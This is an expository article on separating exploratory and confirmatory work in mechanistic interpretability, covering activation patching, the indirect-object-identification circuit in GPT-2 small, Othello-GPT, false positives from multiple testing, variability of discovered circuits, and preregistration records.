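# Separating exploratory and confirmatory phases in mechanistic interpretability research

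## What exploratory and confirmatory research are

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers and operations inside it. Those operations come from training, which adjusts the network's parameters until it performs well, rather than from a designer, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the network has learned to do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) judge success by whether people can use their understanding of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it better.

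In the exploratory phase of mechanistic interpretability research, a researcher looks for a hypothesis and may freely change the question, data and method. In the confirmatory phase, the researcher tests a fixed hypothesis on evidence that wasn't used to form it. Researchers in the field have often moved from the first phase to the second without noticing. Sharkey and colleagues write that conflating hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace".

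### Inside a language model

Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the residual stream, where later layers can use them. After the last layer, the network turns the numbers at the last position into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

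An activation is a number or vector that the network computes internally while processing an input. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour.

The field's standard example of a behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced how OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) completes them. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Its main steps are to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output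 the one that remains. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads' attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

They scored the model by logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 examples the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, reports 79.7% accuracy, presumably because it requires more than a higher logit than one other name. It gives three reasons for choosing the task, which also explain why people keep using it. The answer is a single token and therefore easy to score, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare against.

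Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it, for example through ablation, which removes its contribution. A crude form of ablation sets the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received, and Wang and colleagues found that using it gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name appeared twice.

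Activation patching is more selective. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with its saved value from the first run, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it does, that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The experiment cannot detect components that handle what the two prompts share, such as the fact that both are English sentences about a location. Researchers repeat the patching across layers, positions and pairs of prompts, as *PatchLens* (2026), an account of these methods for non-experts, points out.

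### The two phases

Heimersheim and Nanda report that in practice they use patching in one of two modes. In exploratory patching, they patch components one at a time, usually on narrow variations of a prompt, to see which parts of the model are involved. In confirmatory patching, they patch many components at once, on a wide range of prompts, to check that a proposed circuit includes everything needed for the task.

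Heimersheim and Nanda's distinction is between kinds of experiment, but statisticians use a stricter definition. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, compared definitions from psychology, biology, medicine and other fields, and found broad agreement on two conditions: the researcher states a testable hypothesis in advance, and tests it on data other than those that generated it. A whole-circuit patching experiment on the same prompts that suggested the circuit is confirmatory in Heimersheim and Nanda's sense but exploratory in the statisticians' sense, and only the statisticians' sense bears on how strongly a passed test supports the hypothesis.

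Exploratory research is as legitimate as confirmatory research. Confirmation needs hypotheses, which mostly come from exploration. Feest and Devezer argue in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research* that exploration can itself be planned and systematic. Lange and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and a single study may contain some of each. This becomes a problem when readers cannot tell which parts of a study are exploratory and which are confirmatory.

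The distinction goes back at least to the methodologist Adriaan de Groot in 1956, but it became prominent through psychology's replication crisis, in which many established experimental findings failed to reappear in repeat studies. Wagenmakers and colleagues' *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (2012) partly blamed psychologists' practice, "almost without exception", of choosing their method of analysis after seeing the data. In-Mind's *A Perfect Storm* illustrates the problem with the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes.

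### Why one dataset cannot serve both

When a researcher searches many candidates and keeps those that look good, some of them look good only by luck, and they will still look good when tested on the same data. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide to analysing psychiatric brain scans, demonstrates this with simulated noise. The dataset had 160 samples, half in each of two classes, with 20,000 random features per sample, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. When the analysts used all the data to pick the features that differed most between the classes, their classifier scored 91% on the test samples. When they picked the features from the training samples alone, it scored between 45% and 56%.

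Researchers can sometimes validly use the same data twice. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* gives examples, and quotes a more careful rule from Kriegeskorte and colleagues: reuse invalidates the inference whenever the test statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect). In a patching sweep, the statistic and the criterion are often the same number. The researcher picks the heads whose ablation most reduces the logit difference, then cites that reduction as evidence that those heads matter.

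Selecting effects with a threshold also exaggerates their size. A measured effect is the true effect plus some error, and an effect with an upward error is more likely to pass the threshold. In simulations reported by *Big data approaches to decomposing heterogeneity across the autism spectrum*, significant results overestimated a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations by more than 300% on average with samples of 50, and by more than 350% with samples of 20. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* explains that a stricter threshold admits fewer false positives but makes the exaggeration worse, because a small effect then needs a larger upward error to pass. The effect therefore has to be measured again to learn how large it is.

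Kerr coined the term HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known", in *HARKing* (1998), and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the costs that Kerr attributed to it. HARKing need not be dishonest, since Lange and colleagues point out that hindsight bias can produce it without any intent.

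*Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* looked at 151 studies of the tranquilliser diazepam that counted how many squares a mouse crossed in an open field. Some researchers treated the count as a measure of anxiety and others as a measure of sedation, and their choice closely matched the result they got. If all of them had treated it as a measure of anxiety, 66 of the studies would have had to report that diazepam failed to reduce anxiety, and if all had treated it as a measure of sedation, the other 85 would have had to report that it failed to sedate. None of the 206 studies in the full analysis described the drug's effect as contrary to expectation.

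Interpretability researchers face the same temptation, since an ablation can lower or raise the score and they can invent an explanation for either result. An explanation invented after the result does no harm if it is labeled as such. For example, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that write against the correct answer. They suggested that these heads might hedge the model's predictions, and they called this speculation.

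*Means to valuable exploration* (Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2022) takes its standard for confirmation from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A claim must pass a severe test, which is one the claim would probably fail if it were false. For example, Wang and colleagues claimed that name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to. They fed names through each head's weights and counted how often the same name came out among the top five predictions. The three name movers scored above 95%. The test was severe because an average head scores below 20%, so a head wrongly labelled a copier would very likely have failed.

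### An example with 156 components

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes 144 heads, plus 12 MLPs: 156 components. Suppose that none of them matters for some task, and that a researcher ablates each in turn and applies a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The expected number of components that look important is

156 × 0.05 = 7.8,

or about 8. If the researcher now retests those 8 on fresh prompts, with the same 5% rate, the expected number still standing is

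8 × 0.05 = 0.4.

The initial sweep has almost no severity as a test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 156 components passes is 1 − 0.95^156, or 99.97%, even when none has a real effect. A component named in advance has only a 5% chance of passing the retest by luck. With 8 candidates, though, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about one in three, so a single component that passes is worth checking again.

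Finer searches produce more false positives. The 26 heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues are 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position, which implies well over 2,000 combinations. At a 5% false-positive rate, more than a hundred of them would pass a test by chance.

The expected count of 7.8 false positives assumes that all 156 null hypotheses are true, which is the worst case, and that the real error rate is the advertised 5%. This expected count is the same whether or not the tests are independent, but its spread is not, and components that feed into one another will tend to produce false positives in clumps. Many interpretability studies apply no significance test and simply keep the largest effects. They face the same selection problem, but without a stated error rate from which to calculate the expected number of false positives.

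Real networks produce such false positives too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar result in an untrained version of the language model BERT, with randomised weights. The model's activations on 300 film-review sentences still contained patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and the correlation was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

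A stricter threshold would remove that result. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, so with 156 tests the p-value must be below about 0.0003. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a subtler method on features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into a large dictionary of candidate features. The method aims to keep false positives to 10% of the 129 features it selects. But to apply a correction, researchers need to know how many things they tried, and Höfler and colleagues observe that the true error rate quickly becomes incalculable after several exploratory steps. Researchers who retest a result on fresh data only need to count the retests.

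But fresh data protect only against chance results. If every prompt in the first set names the recipient first, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a head that favours the first name in a sentence will look as if it identifies indirect objects. New prompts with different names in the same order will seem to confirm this every time. If 3 of the 8 candidates were selected because of this flaw, all 3 will pass the retest, and the expected number of candidates that pass rises from 0.4 to about 3.25. Swapping the names to "John and Mary" would expose the error. Höfler and colleagues make the general point that a wrong result can replicate when the study design barely tests the ways the hypothesis might be wrong.

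The flaw can be in the method as well as in the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP after the first layer, but could not do it when they knocked out all of those MLPs together. A researcher who knocked them out only one at a time would therefore have concluded that each was unimportant, and would have reached the same conclusion with fresh prompts.

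### What is different about neural networks

Psychologists have to recruit new participants, but an interpretability researcher with a set of templates can generate 100,000 new prompts for almost nothing. The researcher can therefore largely avoid small samples and the inflated effects that come with them. The researcher can also run the same model on the same prompt again and change only one activation, which nobody can do with a person. Sharkey and colleagues describe this level of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems".

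Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can easily generate new prompts, so they can rarely use the usual excuse for testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, which is that new data are hard to get. But it is just as easy to try another metric, threshold or set of prompts, and each attempt is another opportunity to get a finding by chance. New prompts run through GPT-2 small can support a claim about that model, however many there are, but a claim about transformers in general needs evidence from other models.

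## Quick exploration and how far its findings vary

Interpretability researchers can often get the result of one experiment quickly enough to use it in choosing the next. Most hypotheses about the inside of a network come from this quick, informal work. In doing it, one person also makes dozens of small choices about prompts, metrics and methods, any of which might change what they find.

### Nanda's four stages

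In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who had by then supervised more than 20 papers, divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. In ideation the researcher chooses a problem, often one that a mentor suggests. In exploration the researcher aims only to gain information. Understanding begins when the researcher can write down specific hypotheses and say what evidence would count for or against them. The researcher then tries to become convinced one way or the other. In distillation the researcher compresses the findings into a few claims and builds a case for each that would persuade a sceptical outsider, which Nanda considers a higher bar than convincing oneself.

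Exploration can start from a question as loose as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. Much of the work is finding a better question. Once a researcher notices that it matters where the model stores information about a prompt, they can easily form a testable hypothesis, such as that chat models might store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are already in the understanding stage. They expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they have neither.

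His rule for exploration is to keep asking "am I getting enough information per unit time?" The rule favours many rough experiments over a single careful one, and a small model over a large one where either would do. Researchers start a project confused and choose each experiment based on the results of the last, so they can't run them all at once and have to make each one quick.

Under this rule, believing something false for a few days does little harm, provided the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. Even a close study of a single prompt is acceptable. Nanda worries more about how the stage ends, and advises researchers not to move on as soon as they have a plausible hypothesis. He says they should first ask which results it leaves unexplained and what else could have produced them, because the most likely explanation is usually one they haven't thought of yet.

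Nanda's ideation and exploration stages are clearly exploratory, but the understanding stage is not confirmatory in the statisticians' sense. Nanda expects researchers to slip back into exploring when a hypothesis turns out to be badly posed or an experiment makes no sense. The scheme also has no step for fixing a prediction or setting data aside, so a researcher could follow it and still test a hypothesis on the prompts that suggested it.

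In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team later added a recommendation to time-box exploration, or set its length in advance. The team aims for two weeks in its own work, and every few days the researchers stop to ask what they have found. At the deadline they look for a proxy task, an objective test where the insight should prove useful. If they can't find one, they either drop the project or extend the deadline, at most once.

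One project the team supervised compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the starts of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. This suggested that the base model could already reconsider but was bad at telling when to do so. The researchers then let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to trigger reconsideration. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

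The team lets researchers choose the proxy task after the exploration, to suit what they found. Such a test is still useful because it can fail. But a researcher who tries several proxy tasks and reports only the one that worked is again selecting on the result.

According to the DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores more loosely, following its curiosity and using objective tasks only as a final check. Researchers on one project under Lindsey spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the model's assistant persona. The DeepMind team thinks this freedom suits people with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, who have a high chance of discovering something, but it doesn't expect most of its readers to be in that position.

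### A weekend with Othello-GPT

Nanda's work on Othello-GPT began as exploration and turned into a test, and he published an account of the false starts along with the result.

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white counters and capture lines of each other's counters, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in random legal games, without giving it the state of the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a property off the activations, to recover what was on each square. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for a slightly more powerful probe. The activations therefore contained the state of the board, but apparently not as directions, which is how much of interpretability research assumes networks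 store features.

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that its main results took Nanda about 20 hours over a weekend in 2023. He began without a plan, plotted how much each layer added directly to the logits of legal and illegal moves, looked at attention patterns, and got stuck. He wanted to patch between two games whose boards differed in one respect, but couldn't think of a clean way to make such a pair. So he took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed the last one. This made one square, C0, an illegal next move, and he used the logit for C0 as his score. Among the neurons he patched (single units inside an MLP), number 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of the score by itself.

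Nanda ran the model on 50 games and collected the 30 positions that activated this neuron most. These positions shared no fixed arrangement of black and white counters, and the neuron's activity alternated from move to move within a game. When he relabelled the counters by whose turn it was, he saw that the neuron responded when one player had a counter on D1 and the other had one on E2. A few other neurons also made sense only after relabelling. He guessed that the model, which has to predict moves for both sides, represents each counter as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

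The guess would also explain why the linear probes had failed. A direction for "my counter" represents black counters on black's turns and white counters on white's turns. The sign of the signal for black therefore flips with every move, so a linear probe trained on all turns to find black counters cannot pick it up.

Nanda's instinct was to study more neurons, but he went straight to testing the most important prediction, partly because he was late for work. If his guess was right, a linear probe trained only on black's turns should succeed, and it reached near-perfect accuracy. With "mine" and "theirs" swapped, the probe also worked fairly well on white's turns, though less well in the corners. He then used the probe's direction to reverse a counter's colour in the model's internal representation of the board, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the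 altered board.

The probe was a real test of Nanda's idea. He had written the idea in his notes before he trained the probe, the prediction concerned a different measurement from the one that had suggested it, and Li's linear probes had shown that it could easily fail. But he set no threshold for success, and his interventions were looser. He edited single squares in single games, varied the strength of the edit between 0 and 16, and in one case got good results only after moving the edit to an earlier layer. Nanda says these were the first cases he tried, not a selection of the best, but he still calls them the weakest part of the investigation.

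Better support came later, when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that simple vector arithmetic on the linear representation could control the model's behaviour. Wattenberg had worked on the original study. By Nanda's account, he had expected a non-linear representation, while the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a linear one in a discussion with him. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), by another group, describes a separately designed intervention and reports that the linear representation influenced the next move at certain layers, about halfway through the model.

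One success doesn't show how often 20 hours of exploration produce a useful result. Nanda thinks he was lucky, and people presumably write up unsuccessful attempts less often.

### What the quick tools miss

Nanda wrote that his basic tools "basically just worked", but that he hadn't checked hard enough to be confident they never misled him. Each of the common tools can mislead researchers in a different way.

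An attention pattern shows, for each position in the text, how strongly a head draws on each earlier position. It is easy to plot, but it shows only where a head gets its information. Other weights determine what the head carries, and later layers may not use it, so attention to "Mary" doesn't establish that the head is copying "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name mover head carried entirely different internal signals for different prompt templates while keeping its role. Researchers can also miss what a pattern suggests. Nanda had seen heads in Othello-GPT that attended only to every other move, which hinted at the "mine" and "theirs" scheme, but he recognised the hint only after he had found the scheme another way.

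Top-activating examples are the inputs on which a neuron or feature is most active. They can miss what it does at ordinary activation levels, and they depend on which inputs the researcher searched. Interpreting them also depends on the vocabulary the researcher uses. The positions that most activated neuron 1393 made sense in terms of "mine" and "theirs" but not in terms of black and white. Even the better description was incomplete, because when Nanda used his probe to interpret the neuron's weights, he found an apparent third condition, that C0 be empty.

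The logit lens converts the residual stream after an early or middle layer to logits, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Researchers use it to see at which layer an answer emerges. Direct logit attribution does the same conversion for the output of a single component. Both methods miss information that later layers still have to transform and effects that pass through other components. In Othello-GPT, patching neuron 1393 had a much larger effect than its direct contribution to the logits. In the last MLP, two neurons contributed +2.43 and −2.47 to the same logit. These contributions nearly cancel, so a plot of the whole layer would have shown almost nothing.

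Attribution patching is a shortcut for activation patching. Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, and a detailed map of GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections to patch. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation of gradients that developers also use in training. The estimate for an activation *a* is

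effect ≈ (a_source − a_recipient) · ∂M/∂a

where M is the score, such as the logit difference, and ∂M/∂a is its gradient, meaning how fast the score changes as the activation changes. The gradient comes from the run that receives the patch. To estimate the effect of patching from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, a researcher takes the difference between the two activations and multiplies it by the gradient on the Colosseum prompt. For a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

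The formula treats the score as a straight line between the two activations, so it works for small changes but fails where the score curves. Suppose the score depends on an activation *x* through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which flattens out at both ends. Patching *x* from 8 to 0 lowers the score by about 0.5, from 0.9997 to 0.5. But the slope at *x* = 8 is only 0.000335, so the formula predicts a drop of 8 × 0.000335 ≈ 0.003, and the researcher would conclude that an important activation hardly matters. Estimates for attention heads are prone to this error because the function that sets attention weights also flattens when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position.

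The formula can also fail completely with some choices of score. Researchers often compare the patched model's output with the original's using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Before any patch, the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is zero, its minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so the formula gives an effect of zero for every component in the model.

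Researchers can reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients, but this doesn't always help enough. In models above 160 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found that circuits from such a method kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy on their task. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method that actually patches each connection and removes those with little effect, kept 79% to 99%. Makou and colleagues suggest that ranking connections one by one can produce a disconnected set that doesn't work as a circuit. But they also report that a version of the gradient method has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for such methods, so its quality seems to depend heavily on the task.

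### How much the choices change the answer

Researchers already knew that some of these choices matter. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, noted that its results are sensitive to the threshold and the metric, and Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores vary a lot from input to input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices at once.

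Mahale used attribution patching and related gradient methods to search for circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the same task and model that Wang and colleagues studied. The searches combined seven objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted prompt, two versions of the prompts and five random seeds, which determined the prompts each search used. Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways to ablate, and 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Each search could produce a circuit using any of four metrics and three thresholds, which made 18,480 complete sets of choices, or specifications. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale preregistered the plan, including its pass marks, before the main run.

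One of the seven objectives crashed on every search because of a bug in the software library. Mahale left the bug in place because the library was part of what the study tested. Of the remaining 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it mostly lies in and how widely it spreads, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale chose this form because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit might serve as evidence. The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims:

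F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that led to claim *c*. The flip rate was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if the nine claims had been equally common. The most common claim, that the behaviour was in early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications. The next most common, that it was in late layers, came from 28.5%.

The circuits themselves had little in common. Mahale measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 4%, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 80%. The average, 14%, was still about 45 times the overlap expected by chance for circuits of the median size.

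Agreeing on one of the choices would not have helped much, as Mahale found by comparing only specifications that shared it:

| Choice held fixed | Options in the plan | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt version | 2 | 72.3% |
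| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The choice of metric had the largest effect on the claim but almost no effect on the size of the circuit. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in size. A standards body that compared only the circuits might therefore standardise the ablation method and leave nearly all of the disagreement about claims unresolved.

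Circuit size explains much of the headline figure. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and all 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim. Judging by the counts for each claim, that must have been "early layers, distributed", the most common one. These circuits each contain almost a third of the model's connections, and they provide about two thirds of the support for that claim. A circuit that large probably touches most of the model, so calling it "early" does little to locate the computation. The contradiction between "early" and "late" is partly a difference between very large circuits and small ones.

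To address this, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the claim. The specifications then disagreed about the layers in 27.1% of pairs, still above the preregistered threshold of 20%. When size stays in the claim, the figure for circuits of equal size is 27.5%. Both averages include circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which never disagree with others of the same size. Excluding them raises the 27.5% to about 45%.

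At equal size, discovered circuits were also more stable than random ones, which disagreed in 42.3% of pairs, so the search methods do find something real. But this advantage holds only for circuits of 10 to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits are more stable, because they touch nearly every component and so nearly always lead to the same claim. Without the adjustment for size, random circuits looked more stable overall. Mahale's preregistered prediction that discovered and random circuits would be indistinguishable was wrong.

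The study has other limits. It covers one model and one task, and has a single author. Mahale preregistered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the specifications because no circuit met the threshold. It discarded 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model loses without the circuit. As a result, just over half of the surviving specifications used comprehensiveness. The grid also counts every combination once, however rarely researchers would choose it, so 73.2% is not the chance that two actual research teams would disagree.

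### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Méloux and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained on logical functions. They listed every possible circuit and found many that reproduced the network without error. If the same is true of larger models, some of the disagreement that Mahale measured may be harmless.

Makou and colleagues tested this idea with a copying task in five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads a string of unrelated words, later reads the beginning of the string again, and should then produce the word that came next the first time. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the models' training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each model, which gave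 75 circuits.

Repeating the search within one word-frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6%. Without this comparison, the structure of the circuits would suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. Circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger in the four larger models, and in the largest model, only 15.4% of the connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in every condition.

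The researchers then added the connections found for only one band to the core shared by all the bands. Connections specialized for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words, but the added connections helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

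To check whether their method had found no differences simply because it could not detect them, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components, and their procedure detected the difference. On the copying task, the procedure could have missed effects smaller than about one to three percentage points, and it did not look for specialization inside individual components. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

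They also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on which connections researchers keep when they test it. Some keep only the connections that the search selected, and others keep every connection that leaves a selected component. The looser method raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable, using measures from Makou and colleagues. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, meaning that both got the prompt right or both got it wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

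This shows less than Mahale takes it to show. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. Two circuits that guess between two names will agree half the time and have a kappa of zero, simply because neither does the task. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of prompts, and their kappa is also zero, even though both nearly always do the task. A kappa near zero means that the circuits fail on different prompts. It doesn't show that they work differently when they succeed, which is closer to what Makou and colleagues tested by exchanging connections and activations between conditions.

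The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues used one search method with one threshold per model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In a setup like that, much of the difference between circuits seems to be noise from the search. Mahale pooled hundreds of setups, including many whose circuits barely did the task. A researcher therefore can't conclude that there are two mechanisms just from finding two different circuits. Finding a single circuit also doesn't show that another reasonable method would have pointed to the same layers.

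### Exploring systematically

Feest and Devezer argue that scientists need better standards for exploration itself. They object to a view they find in Wagenmakers and colleagues, that exploration is any analysis done after seeing the data and that almost anything is allowed if the researcher labels it exploratory. They compare this to sending a team to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment. Labelling invalid statistics exploratory, they argue, doesn't make them a reliable way to find good hypotheses. The view also leaves little room for exploration guided by theory, and it lets researchers report only the patterns they like. The statistician John Tukey, who made exploratory data analysis a subject in its own right, wanted it to describe recurring patterns and null results as well as surprises.

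Feest and Devezer describe two main features of exploration. One is that researchers systematically vary the conditions of an experiment or model to map what is possible. The other is conceptual openness: researchers don't yet know whether their existing concepts fit. Work on Othello-GPT illustrates conceptual openness. Li and colleagues looked for black and white counters, and the linear representation appeared only when Nanda replaced those concepts with "mine" and "theirs". More careful statistics on the original labels would not have found it. Mahale's grid illustrates systematic variation, but Mahale also fixed it in advance and attached predictions to it. A single study can therefore explore in Feest and Devezer's sense and confirm in the statisticians' sense.

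Feest and Devezer also want exploration to begin before the data exist. An experimenter designs data to test an earlier hypothesis, and if that hypothesis was poor, further analysis may reveal little of value. The same is true of the templates interpretability researchers use to generate prompts.

They are more sceptical about tying preregistration to the distinction between the two phases. They agree that preregistration helps transparency, but argue that data can confirm a hypothesis without it, provided the researcher is honest. That is true, but without a record readers usually can't tell how many analyses an honest researcher tried first. Their argument is more useful as guidance on how to explore than as a reason to stop recording predictions.

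A researcher can follow Nanda's advice to move fast when looking for a candidate, then vary the choices systematically to decide whether it deserves a proper test. Nanda himself patched between the first pair of games he could construct, without any systematic variation. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating a search and keeping only the connections that most of the runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their circuits. Doing this thoroughly can take a lot of computing, since their extractions used about 736 hours of GPU time. Trying a second metric on a circuit already found takes much less, and in Mahale's grid the metric was the choice that most often changed the claim.

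## Recording predictions before the result is known

Researchers who have found a promising candidate can still choose the metric, the ablation and the prompts for their test after seeing what result each choice would give. Preregistration means writing down the prediction, the analysis and the pass mark before knowing the result. This prevents such choices, or at least lets readers see when someone has made them. Medical researchers adopted the practice for clinical trials, and psychologists did so in response to the replication crisis. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers register their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that timestamps the entry. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures from it when they publish.

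### What a useful record contains

Nanda had a prediction in his notes before he trained his probe on Othello-GPT, but he had no threshold for success. A fuller record of the same test might have looked like this, with thresholds that are only illustrative:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Othello-GPT represents each counter by whether it belongs to the player about to move |
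| Data split | Train a linear probe on black's turns in one set of new games and score it on another set; use none of the games already examined |
| Measure | Error rate averaged over all 64 squares, at a layer named in advance |
| Pass mark | Error below 5% |
| Refuting result | Error above 15% |
| Deviations | Empty at first; a dated entry, with a reason, for every later change |

The record should give a reason for the pass mark. Li's linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% and the more powerful probes 1.7%, so an error below 5% would put the new linear probe close to the powerful ones. The record should also state which error rate would refute the prediction, because otherwise a researcher who gets 12% can call it partial support. With both thresholds recorded, the researcher has accepted in advance that 12% is inconclusive. The prediction should also name all 64 squares. Nanda's probe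 did less well in the corners when he tried it on white's turns, so a researcher could otherwise decide afterwards that corners are a special case.

The log of deviations lets a researcher change a bad plan openly. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who co-wrote *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* and *Don't Interfere with my Art*, mentions in the latter that many of his own preregistered experiments include a section on deviations.

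### What each kind of record can prove

Any of these records can help its author, whose memory of what they expected will drift towards what they found. Readers also need to know that the prediction came first, and some common records show this better than others. A commit is a saved version of a project's files in version-control software such as Git. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result.

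| Form | What establishes the date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private note | Nothing that an outsider can check | The author can write or change it at any time |
| Public forum post | The site's date, and replies from people who read it | The author can often edit the post later |
| Commit in the author's own repository | The author's computer, unless other people copied the repository at the time | The author can set the date by hand and rewrite the history |
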